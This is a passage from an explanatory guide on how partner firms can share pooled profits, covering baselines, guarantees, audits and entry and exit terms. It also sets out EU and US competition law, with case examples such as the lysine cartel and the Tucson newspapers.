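Partners can stop a race for customers or capacity by basing each firm's share on figures from a year that has already ended. If the Norwegian firms had tied their quotas to their 1955 capacity, a new kiln would have earned its owner only the world price for the extra cement, and no firm would have built one just to export at a loss. The year should also predate the negotiations, because a firm that sees the agreement coming can buy market share to get a larger share of the profit.

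However, fixing the baselines weakens the reward for real growth. In the example of A, B and C, it cuts the reward for a new customer from 10.7 to 4 under an equal split of the surplus, because all the growth since the base year then counts as surplus.

### Guaranteeing each firm its stand-alone profit

A guaranteed minimum equal to stand-alone profit makes an equal split of the joint profit acceptable to a large firm. Without it, A receives 400, less than the 600 it earns alone. With it, A receives 600 and the other two share the remaining 600 equally. B then gets 300, the same as it earns alone, and C gets 300 instead of 100. The entire surplus goes to C, so A and B have no reason to prefer the alliance to working alone. Dividing only the surplus is simpler, because every member then keeps its stand-alone profit without needing a guarantee.

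The guarantee can also remove a firm's incentive completely. If A's minimum is a fixed 600, a new customer brings A nothing until the joint profit passes 1,800, when a third of it exceeds 600.

In a bad year the joint profit may not cover everyone's minimum. If a recession cuts it to 900, for example, the three minimums still add up to 1,000. The contract can tie the minimums to an index of the whole market, so that they fall when everyone's business falls, or reduce them all by the same percentage. Either way, the guarantee protects a firm only against a bad division of the profit, not against a fall in the total.

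### Recalculating on a schedule

Updating the figures on a schedule is a compromise between letting them go out of date and encouraging members to work at raising them. Suppose a firm wins a customer who stays for six years and adds 12 a year. Under an equal split of the surplus, the firm receives 24 of the total 72 if the partners never update the baselines, 44 if they update them after three years, and 57 if they update them annually from the second year.

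The longer the interval between counts, the more a firm gains from the customers it has on the counting date. If market share is counted every three years, a customer who signs up just before the count can raise a firm's share for the next three years, even if that customer leaves a month later. Averaging over the whole period removes most of the reason for last-minute campaigns, though the shares then respond more slowly to changes.

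An agreed date also gives a dissatisfied member something to wait for. *The Discontent Cartel Member and Cartel Collapse* traces the end of Germany's 1991–2002 cement cartel to one dissatisfied member, Readymix, which broke the agreement. Updating a Shapley value costs the most, because the trustee needs new coalition values. Members can reduce this cost by updating only when the joint profit or a member's customer numbers have changed by more than an agreed percentage.

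### Audits by the trustee

The trustee can check customer numbers and income against invoices, bank records or app data. It doesn't need to audit every report if the penalty is high enough. Suppose it checks one report in five, and a firm can gain 8 by hiding income. A firm that is caught hands over that gain and pays a penalty. The firm keeps the 8 four times out of five, so the penalty must be more than 32 for hiding income to lose money on average.

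Such penalties are hard to enforce against honest mistakes, which are common when companies record their data differently. The contract therefore needs a margin of error within which a firm only has to correct its figures. Partners should also agree in advance who pays for the audits. A fixed fee for audit work is safer than a percentage of the measured surplus, because a trustee paid a percentage earns more when the surplus looks larger.

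An audit cannot confirm stand-alone profits, so the contract should name the model that estimates them and state who may change its assumptions.

### Entry and exit

An entry fee can persuade the existing members to admit a newcomer that raises all the firms' combined profit. With an equal split of the surplus, D gains 60 a year and the others lose 20 between them. A fee of 20 a year, divided equally among A, B and C, would leave them where they were and D 40 better off. Under the Shapley value, B and C should receive the fee, and A should contribute some of its own gain. A fee based on these estimates takes time to negotiate, and a small firm may not be able to afford it up front.

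Voting rules matter as much as the fee. If each firm has one vote, B and C can block D's entry under the Shapley value even though A gains. If votes follow customer numbers, A can admit any firm it likes, even if this reduces the small members' income. The contract could let a majority admit a newcomer, provided that any member who loses income receives compensation.

The usual exit terms are a notice period, repayment of a share of joint investments and rules on who keeps the customers. Without a notice period, a firm can join for the first profitable months and leave before a shared facility needs replacing. But a long one traps a member whose circumstances have changed, and cautious firms may refuse to join. A trial of a few months with a short notice period, followed by a longer commitment, lets them test the coalition estimates first. Boxreload's experience with Dutch hauliers suggests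 also requiring members to submit all suitable work, not only the trips they do not want.

### When sharing profits is illegal

Many of these terms would also suit a cartel. The lysine cartel, in which producers of an animal-feed additive colluded from 1992 to 1995, set each member's sales based on the previous year's figures. According to Röller and Steen, it also had reporting, auditing and a compensation scheme. The penalties came to around $100 million, and some employees went to prison. Competing firms that pool customers and revenue therefore need legal advice before they exchange data or choose a sharing rule.

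Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. Examples include agreements to fix prices, limit production or share markets. A prohibited agreement is void, so a partner cannot sue for its share of the profit, and fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets all four of its conditions. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Customers must receive a fair share of the benefit. The restrictions must be indispensable to achieving that benefit, and the firms must not be able to eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market. The firms must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and prove it if challenged.

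Luxembourg's competition authority applied the exemption to Webtaxi, a booking service, in 2018. *Stable allocations for choice-based collaborative price setting* reports that several taxi companies used one algorithm to set their fares, and that the authority accepted this was price fixing. It allowed the arrangement because it expected shorter waits and lower prices for passengers and more rides for drivers, and because it considered the companies' combined market share small enough. Another national authority could decide differently, and the case gives little guidance on pooling profits because it was about fares.

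The treaty sets no maximum market share. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, joint selling will probably qualify for the exemption if the partners together have no more than 15% of the market, but this does not cover agreements that fix prices. A separate regulation, which runs until 2035, exempts many joint production agreements up to a combined share of 20%. According to the guidelines, exchanging sensitive data can break the law on its own.

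In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn plain price fixing without examining its effects, but they weigh benefits against harm when firms genuinely combine part of their business. In 2000, the two federal antitrust agencies issued guidelines on how they applied these principles to competitors, including a safe zone for most collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them and referred companies to the statutes and court decisions. Firms should check for new guidance from the agencies before they sign.

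A 1969 US Supreme Court decision shows how much the details of a sharing rule can matter. Two newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, kept separate newsrooms but set their prices jointly and divided their pooled profits in a fixed ratio. The Court ruled against them, partly because profit pooling reduced their incentive to compete for readers and advertisers. Their ratio had the same effect as the fixed market shares under which C receives 1.2 of the 12 that a new customer brings.

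During a strike in southern California in 2003, supermarket chains agreed that any chain whose sales rose above its historical share would pay the others 15% of the excess. A federal appeals court refused in 2011 to condemn this agreement without a full examination of its effects. Each chain kept 85% of any extra revenue, and the agreement was temporary, so the chains still had reason to compete.

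Uber, Lyft and Via would have struggled under either set of rules, because together they carried nearly all of Manhattan's ride-hailing passengers in 2019. Dividing their whole joint profit would have been the riskiest choice, because it weakens competition for every passenger, including those who travel alone. The firms would probably have had a better chance if each had kept setting its own fares and they had shared only the savings from rides that combined passengers of different firms.
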